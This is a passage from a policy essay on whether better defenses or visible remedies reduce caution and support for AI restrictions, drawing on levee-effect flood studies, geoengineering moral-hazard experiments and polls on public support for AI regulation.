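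Better security outside AI companies could affect releases by changing which models count as dangerous. Under OpenAI's policy, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If the owners of those systems improve their security, a model with the same skills might no longer reach that level, and OpenAI could release it with fewer safeguards even if nobody at the company felt safer.

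Such a change would be rational offsetting if every likely target had improved. But the definition covers only well-defended systems, so a model could fall below the threshold while hospitals with outdated software remained just as exposed. Also testing models against poorly defended targets would show whether those targets had become safer.

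## The levee effect: how protection increases what is exposed

Protection can also increase how much a disaster would destroy. When a town builds a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it, families and companies often move onto that land because the levee makes it seem safe. This growth in the people and property exposed to a hazard is called the levee effect. It differs from the Peltzman effect, in which a driver with better brakes takes less care. Every household behind a levee may be as careful as before, but a flood that gets over the top will do more damage because there are more households.

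Many flood researchers use "levee effect" more broadly, to include a drop in private preparation, or call the whole process the "safe development paradox". The drop in preparation is closer to lulling, and researchers can't detect it by counting houses.

### From fewer small floods to a larger disaster

The full argument has five steps:

1. The levee stops small, frequent floods.
2. Residents forget what flooding is like, and newcomers have never experienced it.
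3. People build more behind the levee and keep more valuable property there.
4. Households and businesses prepare less.
5. A flood eventually overtops or breaches the levee and causes a larger loss than it would have before.

*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh where many people moved after engineers built levees in 1964. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. We can't tell from one village how many would have died without the levees.

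Suppose a river floods a town once every 10 years and each flood destroys half of the town's $100 million of property, for an average loss of $5 million a year. A levee cuts the frequency to once every 100 years, which would reduce the average loss to $0.5 million a year if nothing else changed. But the property behind the levee doubles to $200 million, and people prepare so little that a flood now destroys three quarters of it. The average loss is then $1.5 million a year.

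On the scale used for road safety devices, f is about −0.2, so the town has lost only about a fifth of the expected gain. But a single flood now costs $150 million instead of $50 million. Whether the town is safer depends on whether it can recover from a loss that size.

### Observations behind real levees

The Dutch have long built on land protected from floods. Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018) report in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* that the country's flood-prone urban area grew sixfold during the twentieth century. The share of Dutch urban land in flood-prone areas dropped substantially after a catastrophic flood in 1953, then rose again from about 27 to 31 percent as the government built new defenses.

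The sixfold growth alone is weak evidence of a levee effect, because Dutch cities would have expanded anyway. Di Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish how much is built, which depends on population and the economy, from where it is built, which levees can influence. The later rise from 27 to 31 percent is more relevant because it concerns location, although other attractions of low-lying land may also explain it.

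Since the 1960s, the Jamuna River in Bangladesh has had a levee on its right bank but not on its left. Ferdous and colleagues compared population growth on the two banks, and in two right-bank towns, Sirajganj and Gaibandha. The towns grew at a similar rate before the levee, but afterward Sirajganj, which has the stronger protection, grew much faster.

In another comparison, the protected district of Shahjadpur gained 22 people per square kilometer a year over about 30 years, while unprotected Nagarpur gained 10. Shahjadpur was already more crowded, but it also grew by a larger percentage, roughly 60 percent compared with 40 percent. Growth may partly explain the protection, because a growing town has a stronger claim to a good levee.

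Ferdous and colleagues also compared deaths in the severe flood of 2017. About 3 people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and 1 in the unprotected one. In the towns, the rate was 2 in Sirajganj and 1 in Gaibandha. Water covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land, so the extent of the flooding doesn't explain the difference. But given the areas' populations, these rates amount to fewer than a dozen deaths in total, so one capsized boat could have changed the result. Literacy also differed between the towns. Ferdous and colleagues urge caution, and note that the protected areas suffer less damage from ordinary floods and have had more economic growth.

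In 2005 the Australian town of Lismore completed a levee designed to hold back a flood of a size expected once every 10 years. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (Gissing, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 50 of the town's roughly 400 flood-prone businesses in late 2016 and early 2017. Eighty percent had a flood plan, compared with 97 percent of 73 businesses in a similar survey in 2002. About a third thought preparation had become less important since the levee was built, and about a third overestimated how much protection it gave.

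The levee overtopped for the first time in March 2017. In another survey afterwards, 14 of 15 businesses said the community had become less prepared since the levee was built, though the recent flood may have influenced their answers.

The fall from 97 to 80 percent is probably too large to be chance, but the levee may not explain all of it. The 2002 survey was a year after a flood, when most owners would remember why they needed a plan, while the later one followed some 16 years without a flood in the town center. Interviewers also met owners in person in 2002 but phoned them in the later survey. Public education may have kept the fall smaller than it would otherwise have been.

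Lismore shows little sign of a building boom. A four-story office went up on a site that had stood empty for about 50 years, but businesses were not eager to invest despite the council's encouragement. Gissing and colleagues think flood risk probably deterred them. Preparation can therefore decline without much growth in exposure.

### A simulation of the European Union

*The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) estimates how large the effect could be across the European Union. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which households and regional governments each follow rules for making decisions. The governments raise dikes when the benefits exceed the costs. They consider raising them every six years in one scenario and only after a flood in the other.

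If governments review protection regularly, average yearly damage to homes in 2050 is about €4.5 billion, compared with about €10 billion if they wait for floods. But regular reviews make extreme floods more destructive. The extra damage from a flood with a 1-in-500 chance in any year adds up to €53 billion across all regions. Haer and colleagues stress that such floods would not hit every region at once, so this total isn't a forecast for one disaster. The average increase in damage is between 4.4 and 8.6 percent, depending on how rare the flood is.

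Higher dikes increase extreme losses in the model for two reasons. More people live in flood-prone areas, about 76 million in 2050 compared with 66 million if protection had no effect on where people live. Fewer homes also have flood-proofing or raised floors, 36 percent instead of 39 percent in the average region. Haer and colleagues call the lack of household protection the main cause, but their totals suggest that population growth in flood-prone areas matters at least as much.

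Haer and colleagues built the assumption that levees attract people into their simulation, so its results can't show that they do. They took the size of the response from a study of Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000, which compared population growth where protection had improved with growth elsewhere. The response may differ in other countries, but in tests on three countries, doubling it raised extreme flood damage by only about 6 percent, and halving it lowered the damage by about 3 percent.

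The households' forgetfulness is also an assumption. They overestimate the danger just after a flood and then worry less each year. After five years without another flood, they give the last one less than a tenth of the weight they first gave it.

In Haer and colleagues' model, requiring builders to raise new houses made the increase in extreme damage much smaller, and having households judge the risk correctly reduced it even further. With correct judgment, damage from the 1-in-500 flood was €96 billion lower than in the scenario with forgetful households and governments that acted only after floods. Insurance discounts or tax relief for flood-proofing might move households in this direction, but the model assumes that all households judge the risk correctly, so its result is an upper limit on the benefit from such incentives.

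### Flood maps and insurance conditions

The United States uses insurance to influence what people build. The National Flood Insurance Program offers cover only in communities that adopt its minimum building rules, such as raising new houses, for the mapped 100-year floodplain. This is the land with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Buyers there who borrow from a federally backed or regulated lender must purchase flood insurance.

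A rule that stops at a line on a map may encourage building just beyond it. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024), in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, examined 2,330 counties and found that 24 percent of all developed land in 2019 lay outside the mapped floodplain but within 250 meters of it. In ASFPM's *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, Sanchez explains that this land is attractive because people there avoid the insurance and building requirements but still live close to the water.

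Flood risk extends beyond the floodplain boundary. Sanchez and colleagues estimate that in Beaufort County, North Carolina, Hurricane Florence in 2018 flooded 1,989 buildings that were outside the floodplain but within 250 meters of it, or 23 percent of all the buildings flooded in the county.

However, the national figures don't show that the floodplain boundary caused the concentration. People also build near rivers and coasts for the views, trade and flat land. Developed land covered 15 percent of the first 250 meters outside the floodplain and 14 percent of the next 250 meters, so there was no sharp peak at the boundary. Between 2001 and 2019, the developed area grew by 17 to 20 percent in every zone outside the floodplain, including 18 percent in the nearest one. If the rules had been pushing builders just across the boundary during those years, growth should have been fastest in the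 nearest zone.

The rules may have limited exposure inside the floodplain, where the developed area grew by only 13 percent. Even so, builders added more than 3,000 square kilometers there. Wet ground or buyers who would have avoided the river anyway may also explain some of the slower growth. Sanchez and colleagues project faster growth inside the floodplain than outside by 2060, at 18 percent compared with 7 to 8 percent, but their simulation assumes no change in policy and no response to rising flood danger.

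Conditions on building are weakest where the levee effect is most likely. In *Unnatural Disaster*, a 2008 article on flooding along the Mississippi, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers says that floodplain management ends behind a levee that meets the federal flood insurance program's requirements, so developers can build as if the floodplain no longer existed. Lismore's 2014 floodplain plan, by contrast, proposed that a quarter of the floor area of new buildings in the town center sit at or above a set flood level, and that an engineer certify that each building could survive a 1-in-500-year flood.

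### How consistent the evidence is

Most published studies support the levee effect. In the conference abstract *When risk reduction backfires*, Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies published up to November 2025 and judged that 69.6 percent gave conclusive evidence of a levee effect or safe development paradox. Only three studies (5.4 percent) reported that it was absent or had been counteracted.

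These figures probably overstate how certain the levee effect is. Fusinato and colleagues note that 42.9 percent of the studies looked only at exposure, and don't accept growth behind a levee as sufficient proof. Residents may have moved there for work and may still be well prepared. The problem has worsened, with more than two thirds of the studies from 2024 and 2025 measuring exposure alone.

Reviewers' search methods may also favor positive results. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (Breen, Kebede and König, 2022) used the search terms "safe development paradox", "levee effect" and "safety dilemma". A researcher who studies a protected town and finds no such effect has less reason to use these terms. The review's list also mixes field studies with simulations, commentaries and other reviews, so its length is a poor measure of how often the effect occurs.

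Evidence on preparation varies more between places. Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe surveys in northeastern Italy, where residents strongly agreed (4.49 out of 5 on average) that protective works made people feel safe, and tended to believe that the works ruled out serious damage. But in Germany and France, households in protected areas sometimes took more precautions than households elsewhere. Protected German households were also more likely to have flood insurance, which Di Baldassarre and colleagues attribute to the design of the German insurance system.

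Protection can also be intended to increase exposure. Di Baldassarre and colleagues point out that governments often build levees so that people can work and trade on valuable land. Decades of income may justify a larger loss in a rare flood. Accepting that risk is a mistake only if people misjudged the danger, or if the loss falls on people who did not share in the income.

### How investment and protection justify each other

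The levee effect can occur even when everyone judges the danger correctly. Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Private investment and government protection*, analyze a government that decides how much to protect a place while private investors decide how much to build there. They show that if protection attracts investment, each extra unit of protection can be worth more than the one before, contrary to the usual assumption in economics, because it protects more property.

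An invented example shows how this can produce two stable outcomes. A valley has a 10 percent chance each year of a flood that destroys everything, and a levee would cut that to 1 percent. A port worth $50 million earns 12 percent a year and stays with or without the levee. Other businesses would invest $150 million but earn only 5 percent a year, so they come only if there is a levee. The levee costs $6 million a year.

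If only the port is there, a levee prevents an average loss of $4.5 million a year, which doesn't justify its cost, so the government doesn't build it and the other businesses stay away. If all the businesses are there, the levee prevents an average loss of $18 million a year and is easily worth building. In both situations, the government and the investors are acting sensibly, given what the other side does.

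After subtracting flood losses and the cost of the levee, the valley earns $1 million a year without the levee and $5.5 million with it, so development is better. But if the levee costs $12 million a year, the developed valley loses $0.5 million a year. Once the businesses had arrived, the government would still keep the levee, since $18 million is more than $12 million, even though society as a whole would have been better off if development had never started.

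A government that only asks whether the next improvement is worth its cost can therefore settle on the worse outcome. Kousky and colleagues conclude that the government must compare the possible outcomes as a whole. They add that it usually doesn't know how much investment will follow, so it should also consider the value of being able to increase protection later. In the valley, for example, the government might build a small levee on foundations that could support a higher one.

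### Dependence on AI and on old software

The flood evidence applies to AI only by analogy, because rivers and computer networks fail in different ways. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans and assign beds. After a successful national patching program, its managers consider these systems safe enough to use in every department and stop training staff to do the work by hand. Everyone may still follow the security rules carefully, but one successful attack would now interrupt the care of many more patients.

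A restriction could have a similar effect. If the government keeps criminals from getting models that can find software flaws, a water company may see no urgency in replacing an old control system, and may even connect more pumps to it. If the capability spreads anyway, which Kapoor and Narayanan compare to a dam breaking, attackers will find more equipment running outdated software than when the restriction began.

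Some differences could make the effect worse for AI. Unlike a flood, a criminal can choose a target and may prefer a hospital that can't work without its computers, so dependence can raise the chance of an attack as well as the damage. Many hospitals may also use the same AI product, and one flaw in it could affect every customer in the same week, whereas the European totals add up floods that would almost never happen together. However, a hospital can disconnect software faster than a city can move houses, if staff still know how to work without it.

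Growing dependence on AI also affects how far a better defense justifies looser restrictions. In the constructed example with 100 units of harm, a defense that stopped 40 percent of the harm lowered the best level of restriction from 0.5 to 0.3. If people then rely more on AI because of that defense, and the potential harm rises by two thirds, the best level returns to 0.5 and the defense no longer justifies any loosening. A legislature that relaxed the rules based on the old level of dependence would have relaxed them too far, even if it had measured the defense correctly.

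Di Baldassarre and colleagues list the data that researchers need to test for a levee effect, ideally over several decades. Each has a rough equivalent for hospitals and utilities:

| Flood data | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Yearly peak river flows | Attempted and successful attacks each year |
| Dates and heights of levees | Dates and tested strength of defenses and restrictions |
| People, property and land use on the floodplain | Services that stop without AI, the people who need them, and equipment running unsupported software |
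| Preparedness, warnings and insurance | Backups, manual drills, and hours of normal service possible with AI switched off |

Hospitals may adopt AI because it gets better or cheaper, so a rise in AI use after a new defense would not be enough to show a levee effect. The Dutch population study suggests a stronger test. If a government funded hospital defenses in some regions two years before others, researchers could check whether dependence on AI grew faster in the early regions after the funding arrived, but had not done so before. They would also need to check that the same grants had not paid for new AI systems.

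A national restriction is harder to study because it applies everywhere at once. Some utilities run old software that the restricted models could attack, while others have systems those models couldn't reach, and researchers could compare the two groups. If only the vulnerable group replaced old software more slowly after the restriction began, complacency would be a plausible explanation. Budgets and maintenance schedules from before the restriction would help show whether those utilities had already planned to wait.

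## Moral hazard in climate policy: whether a visible remedy reduces support for restrictions

Climate researchers have tested whether people still want limits on emissions after learning that a remedy could reduce the damage from climate change, a question much like the one about AI. Most of these experiments measure support for a policy or a cause, so they are more relevant to AI restrictions than studies of drivers and flood-prone towns, which measure how careful people are or where they build.

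In many studies of moral hazard in climate policy, the remedy is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might work quickly and cheaply, but it would leave carbon dioxide in the air, and scientists are unsure of its side effects. The restriction is often a carbon tax, which makes emissions more expensive.

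### An insurance term without an insurance contract

Critics of geoengineering often call their worry "moral hazard". *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes Albert Lin's 2013 analogy, in which geoengineering research is the insurance policy, the government is the insurer and the public is the insured.

The analogy with insurance fails on compensation, because nobody has promised to cover the public's losses if geoengineering disappoints. People who relaxed about emissions would bear part of the loss themselves, and the rest would fall on other countries and later generations. In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner list alternative names for moral hazard, including "risk compensation" and "lack of self-control".

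A fall in support for emission cuts could also be rational offsetting. The experiments measure how much support changes, but not how large a change the remedy would justify.

### Support after reading about geoengineering

*Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,571 American adults in June 2020. A random half read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering, and the other half read nothing about it. Everyone then said how they would vote on a national tax of $15 per ton of carbon dioxide, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Support was 68.7 percent among those who had read the summary and 65.5 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

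The difference grew to 3.5 percentage points and became statistically significant when Cherry and colleagues adjusted for respondents' characteristics and opinions. However, respondents gave some of these opinions, such as how well the tax would work, after reading the summary, so the adjustment could distort the result if the summary changed those opinions too. The rise came from people with egalitarian or communitarian views. Support rose from 79.8 to 86.1 percent among egalitarians but stayed at about 46 percent among people who favor a clear social hierarchy.

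Survey respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their experiment. Each of their 2,284 American participants read about abortion, gene editing, and either geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could then donate the money to a climate charity. The researchers also recorded clicks on a climate petition, support for a carbon tax, and plans to reduce personal emissions.

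Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these measures. Of those who read about it, 15.4 percent donated to the climate charity, compared with 14.8 percent of those who read about racism. Average support for the carbon tax was 3.71 in the geoengineering group and 3.80 in the racism group, on a five-point scale. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo concluded that any effect on the share of donors was smaller than 5 percentage points. The margin of error allows for a fall of nearly 3 percentage points, or almost a fifth of the donors. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large response, but a moderate one remains possible.

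People who read about ordinary emission cuts were the most likely to say they would reduce their own emissions, averaging 3.45, compared with 3.25 after the text on geoengineering and 3.29 after the one on racism. The gap between the emission-cut and racism groups did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. If it is real, the geoengineering text took the place of a message that would have encouraged people, rather than discouraging them itself. A remedy could likewise weaken support for restrictions just by taking up space in the news.

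Another experiment, with 2,509 US residents in April 2024, suggests why the average effect is so small. Reading about reflective particles did not significantly change support for a set of eight emissions policies. But readers became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, and more worried that inaction would lead to the use of harmful, unproven technologies. Many apparently took the proposal as a sign of how bad global warming had become.

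### Advertisements on Facebook

In 2018, Merk and Wagner tested behavior outside a survey by placing Facebook ads for a large American environmental organization. About 340,000 users saw one of the ads. Some ads promoted "rational" or "sensible" climate policy through clean technology, and others, nearly identical, were about solar geoengineering. The two kinds of ads attracted similar numbers of "likes" for the organization's page.

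An ad attacking the oil industry gave a different result. The version that called geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse" got fewer likes from environmentally minded liberals than a version that attacked the industry without mentioning geoengineering (a difference of 0.74 percentage points), but more from conservatives (0.61 points). Merk and Wagner think this happened because the version without geoengineering attracted liberals and repelled conservatives.

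In 2019 they ran ads asking users with an interest in the environment to sign up for the organization's newsletter. Some ads presented geoengineering or carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it) as a distraction from cutting emissions. Others presented it as a way to avoid cutting them. The table shows the percentage of users who signed up.

| Subject of the ad | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
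|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| Carbon removal as a distraction | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Carbon removal instead of cuts | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Geoengineering as a distraction | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Geoengineering instead of cuts | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Among liberals, sign-ups were 36 to 57 percent lower for the ads that mentioned a remedy. That is a large effect, but Merk and Wagner report little effect overall. They give more weight to the full set of results, including a campaign for likes in which the same messages made little consistent difference.

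A missing sign-up is also hard to interpret. The ads that presented a remedy as a replacement for emission cuts asked for help in exploring that remedy, so someone who strongly favored cuts might well have ignored them. Merk and Wagner treat such cases inconsistently. In 2018 they would have counted extra likes for "sensible" geoengineering as crowding out, but in 2019 they counted fewer sign-ups as crowding out.

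The "distraction" ads are harder to dismiss because, like the ordinary ad, they asked for help with cutting emissions. But they were also longer and introduced an unfamiliar technology, and that alone may have lost some readers.

### Games in which one player's remedy affects the others

Governments would decide on geoengineering knowing that other governments might use it too. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* by having 120 students play an online game for money in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, each player received 100 units of game currency and could invest some of it in mitigation, which reduced losses for the whole group. From the sixth round on, some students could also use geoengineering after seeing how much the group had invested.

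The students who had the option of geoengineering invested more. Before the sixth round, average investment was about 48 units in both sets of sessions. Afterward, it fell to 41.0 units with geoengineering and 32.6 without.

The rules of the game probably explain this result. Geoengineering was free, the whole group received the highest level that any member chose, and too much of it caused losses. On average, groups ended up with about 25 percent more than was best for them. Players could reduce the damage from another member's overuse by investing in mitigation, because that reduced the need for geoengineering.

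*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, the other players showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers somewhat expected it.

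Such an expectation can do harm even when it is wrong, because policymakers may hold back a useful remedy. By analogy, an official who wrongly believed that voters would abandon AI licensing after a successful patching program might postpone the program or keep quiet about it, leaving hospitals exposed for no benefit.

### When geoengineering or carbon removal did reduce support

Some experiments have found crowding out. In 2019, Kaitlin Raimi and three colleagues reported that reading about geoengineering could make Americans less supportive of emission cuts. According to the carbon-tax paper by Cherry and colleagues, this happened when Raimi's team presented geoengineering as a major solution to climate change.

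Studies of carbon removal also disagree. In 2017, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that learning about it could reduce support for emission cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. Hart and colleagues found no such effect in 2022, after accounting for the effect of simply reading about climate change. The evidence so far is too mixed to show that carbon removal reassures people more than geoengineering does, although one might expect it to, since it is less frightening and deals with the cause of warming more directly.

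### Small remedies and larger policies

The clearest evidence that a remedy can reduce support for restrictions comes from a much more modest remedy, a "nudge", which steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. In six experiments published in 2019, researchers asked Americans about a nudge that automatically enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan they could leave, and about a carbon tax of $40 per ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided what to adopt.

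When the carbon tax was the only option, 70 percent of participants in the first experiment supported it. When they could also choose the nudge, only 55 percent supported the tax, although they were free to adopt both. In a later experiment that emphasized the cost of the tax, adding the nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent. Adding a nudge toward retirement saving did not reduce support for the tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to choose two policies.

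The effect also appeared in a survey of 641 alumni of a public policy school, over half of whom had held a position with some influence on policy. Among those who considered the carbon tax before the nudge, 76 percent supported the tax, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first.

Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although it would reduce emissions by much less. When people overrate a weak remedy, even a small loss of support for the stronger policy can cancel the remedy's benefit. If a tax would cut emissions by 20 units and a nudge by 1, the nudge does net harm once it lowers the tax's chance of becoming law by more than 5 percentage points.

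Correcting the mistake restored support for the tax. In the last experiment, 60 percent of people supported the tax when they considered the nudge first, but 72 percent did when they also learned how little the nudge would achieve. Telling them that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes had a similar effect. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge, which suggests that a government can be frank about a remedy's limits without reducing support for it.

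Like a nudge, people's own energy saving can reduce their support for a carbon tax. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan, where the government had encouraged households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Half of them first ticked off their own energy-saving actions on a checklist. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota 2017) reported that this half was about 13 percent less likely than the rest to support a higher carbon tax.

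Werfel argues that this happened because the checklist made people feel they had already done enough. A list with a single very easy action had no effect on support, presumably because it gave little sense of progress. When he sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before, opposition to government action grew most among those who ticked the most boxes. He also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself explained the effect, but the results were inconclusive.

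A New Zealand experiment, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), also found crowding out. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, 1,846 owners of small rural properties took part, and some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. This reminder lowered support for climate policy in agriculture but was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy. As with the retirement nudge, the effect was strongest when both measures addressed the same problem.

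*Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. It reduced support only under certain conditions, such as when the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. People who say they have done enough may therefore be protecting their own budgets.

### What decides the direction

A remedy that sounds alarming is less likely to weaken support for restrictions. Reading about solar geoengineering made people in the 2024 survey more worried about technology, whereas a green electricity plan gives people little to fear. This may explain why the geoengineering proposal had no clear effect on support for emission cuts, while a change in the default electricity plan reduced support for a carbon tax.

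Whether the remedy seems sufficient also matters. The optimistic account of geoengineering and the long checklist gave people reason to think that little more was necessary. The single easy action did not, and neither did the nudge once people knew how little it would achieve. But perceived effectiveness cannot fully explain the results, because the nudge also reduced support for the tax among some people who knew that the tax would work better.

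There is less evidence on whether presenting two measures as complementary helps. Among moderates in the Facebook campaign for likes, 3.56 percent responded when the ad presented geoengineering as a distraction from necessary emission cuts, and 2.40 percent when it presented it as a replacement for them. Among liberals in the newsletter campaign, the replacement message did better. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting household actions as steps toward the larger goal of limiting climate change. A government could likewise describe patching as one part of a program that also includes restrictions.

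### From geoengineering to software patches

The evidence that a remedy can strengthen support for restrictions applies poorly to patching. Spraying particles into the stratosphere is unfamiliar and frightening, while most people have installed hundreds of software updates. Students in the game also had reason to fear another player's geoengineering, but people have no such reason to fear someone else's patching. A sea wall would be a better comparison, but none of these experiments tested one.

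Among the remedies tested, the green electricity plan is the most like a patch because it is familiar, painless and automatic. Across versions of the experiment, it lowered support for the carbon tax by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points, though not every drop was statistically significant. If voters respond similarly to AI defenses, the effect could easily decide a close vote.

A visible remedy may reduce support for restrictions less in AI than in climate policy. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, while a licensing rule for AI developers puts most of its visible cost on companies. The evidence in *Moderating spillover* suggests that people would then have less reason to use the remedy as an excuse to oppose the rule. A restriction that took away a chatbot they use every day would be more like the tax. Defensive programs can also alarm people, as Anthropic's did when it announced flaws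 in every major operating system.

The surveys measured opinions within minutes of people reading a short text. A real defensive program would bring years of news and political argument, and the first reaction could fade or grow in that time. Merk and Wagner also warn that a response on Facebook may not reflect a change in people's broader beliefs.

A remedy can also weaken a restriction without changing voters' views. Merk and Wagner suggest that crowding out may depend more on what policymakers think the public believes, and on vested interests. Some legislators would use a patching program only as an excuse to oppose AI licensing, but others may sincerely change their minds, as the policy school alumni seem to have done.

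The nudge experiments also suggest a way to limit the effect. An agency that announces thousands of newly discovered software flaws could say in the same announcement how many remain unpatched.

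## Public and legislative support for AI restrictions when defenses and attacks are visible

Researchers have studied some steps of the argument directly for AI. People who see more danger in AI tend to want more limits on it, and reading a short text can change how they feel about the technology. It is much harder to tell whether news of better defenses makes voters want fewer limits or changes what legislators do.

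### Perceived danger and support for limits

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The paper measured perceived risk as the average of the four ratings. Respondents also rated policies to slow AI development, and bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

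Among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points), support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher (about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale) and support for bans was 0.59 higher (about 1 point). These figures control for age, politics, trust and several other differences between respondents.

These results compare different people at one time, so they don't show that hardening would lower support. Someone who dislikes AI in general may call it dangerous and want to ban it, without either opinion causing the other. Someone who already favors a ban may rate the danger higher to match that view.

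Hardening might also do little to reduce this kind of perceived risk, which includes human extinction. Even if a patching program lowered perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations and the whole correlation were causal, support for slowing AI would fall by only about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale.

Trust could also matter. At the same level of perceived risk, people who trusted AI companies more gave less support to slowing AI, while people who trusted government more gave more. One guess from these correlations is that a company that impressed the public with its defensive work might weaken support for limits even if AI seemed as dangerous as before, while a government program that did so might strengthen it.

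A newer survey suggests that much of the support would remain even if people came to see AI as far less dangerous. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports on 1,330 American adults questioned in February and March 2026. According to the center's *AI Topline* (2026), interviewers asked whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. Overall, 65 percent answered "too little". The share was 83 percent among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, but still 43 percent among those who expected a very positive one. The last figure is rough because only 84 people were in that group.

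### What happens when people read good or bad news

Randomized experiments avoid comparing different kinds of people. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, others read that it could use as much electricity as a whole country, and a control group read neither.

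The texts had a large effect on beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news improved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points and the bad news worsened it by 29.4. But support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, falling by 4.2 points after the good news and rising by 5.4 after the bad.

The claim in the paper's abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation is too strong. The combined effect of the positive messages was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.069), although the version that cited a news article lowered support by a statistically significant 6 points. Even that drop would leave average support well above zero, since the control group averaged about 42.

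The good news had a much larger effect on support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling, which rose by 15.4 points. News of AI-assisted patching might likewise increase support for funding the patches more than it reduces support for limits on AI. The comparison is loose because Brodeur and colleagues asked about environmental rules and told people about a benefit of AI, not about protection from attack.

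Longer texts may have larger effects. In one earlier experiment, a single sentence about AI's benefits left support for developing AI almost unchanged (59 percent, compared with 58 percent in the control group), while a sentence about its dangers lowered support to 55 percent. In a 2024 experiment with 3,165 respondents, mock news articles of over 400 words strongly influenced beliefs about AI and support for developing it. However, people who support developing AI can also want strict rules for it.

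Perceived danger and support for regulation can also change by different amounts. Another experiment gave 1,200 Americans fearful, hopeful or mixed messages about existential risk from AI. Fearful messages raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful ones raised support for regulation the most, partly because they made people think regulation would work. A successful patching program could have a similar effect if people took it as proof that the danger is manageable.

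Worrying more about one of AI's dangers doesn't seem to make people worry less about the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophes without reducing concern about current harms. Many people also worry mainly about things that better software security doesn't protect, such as jobs and schoolwork. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk had the least.

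In an experiment reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a company whose AI had feelings. Some learned that the company had safeguards against the AI suffering, some learned that it had none, and some heard nothing about safeguards. This information strongly affected their support for the company's project. But the safeguards protected the AI, and the question was about a company's project rather than a law.

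### What the 2026 polls offered people

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, which the institute designed and published itself. It used online panels that people had chosen to join. In several questions, voters had to pick one of two policies:

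| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Ban on local data centers | Data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
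| Ban on local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

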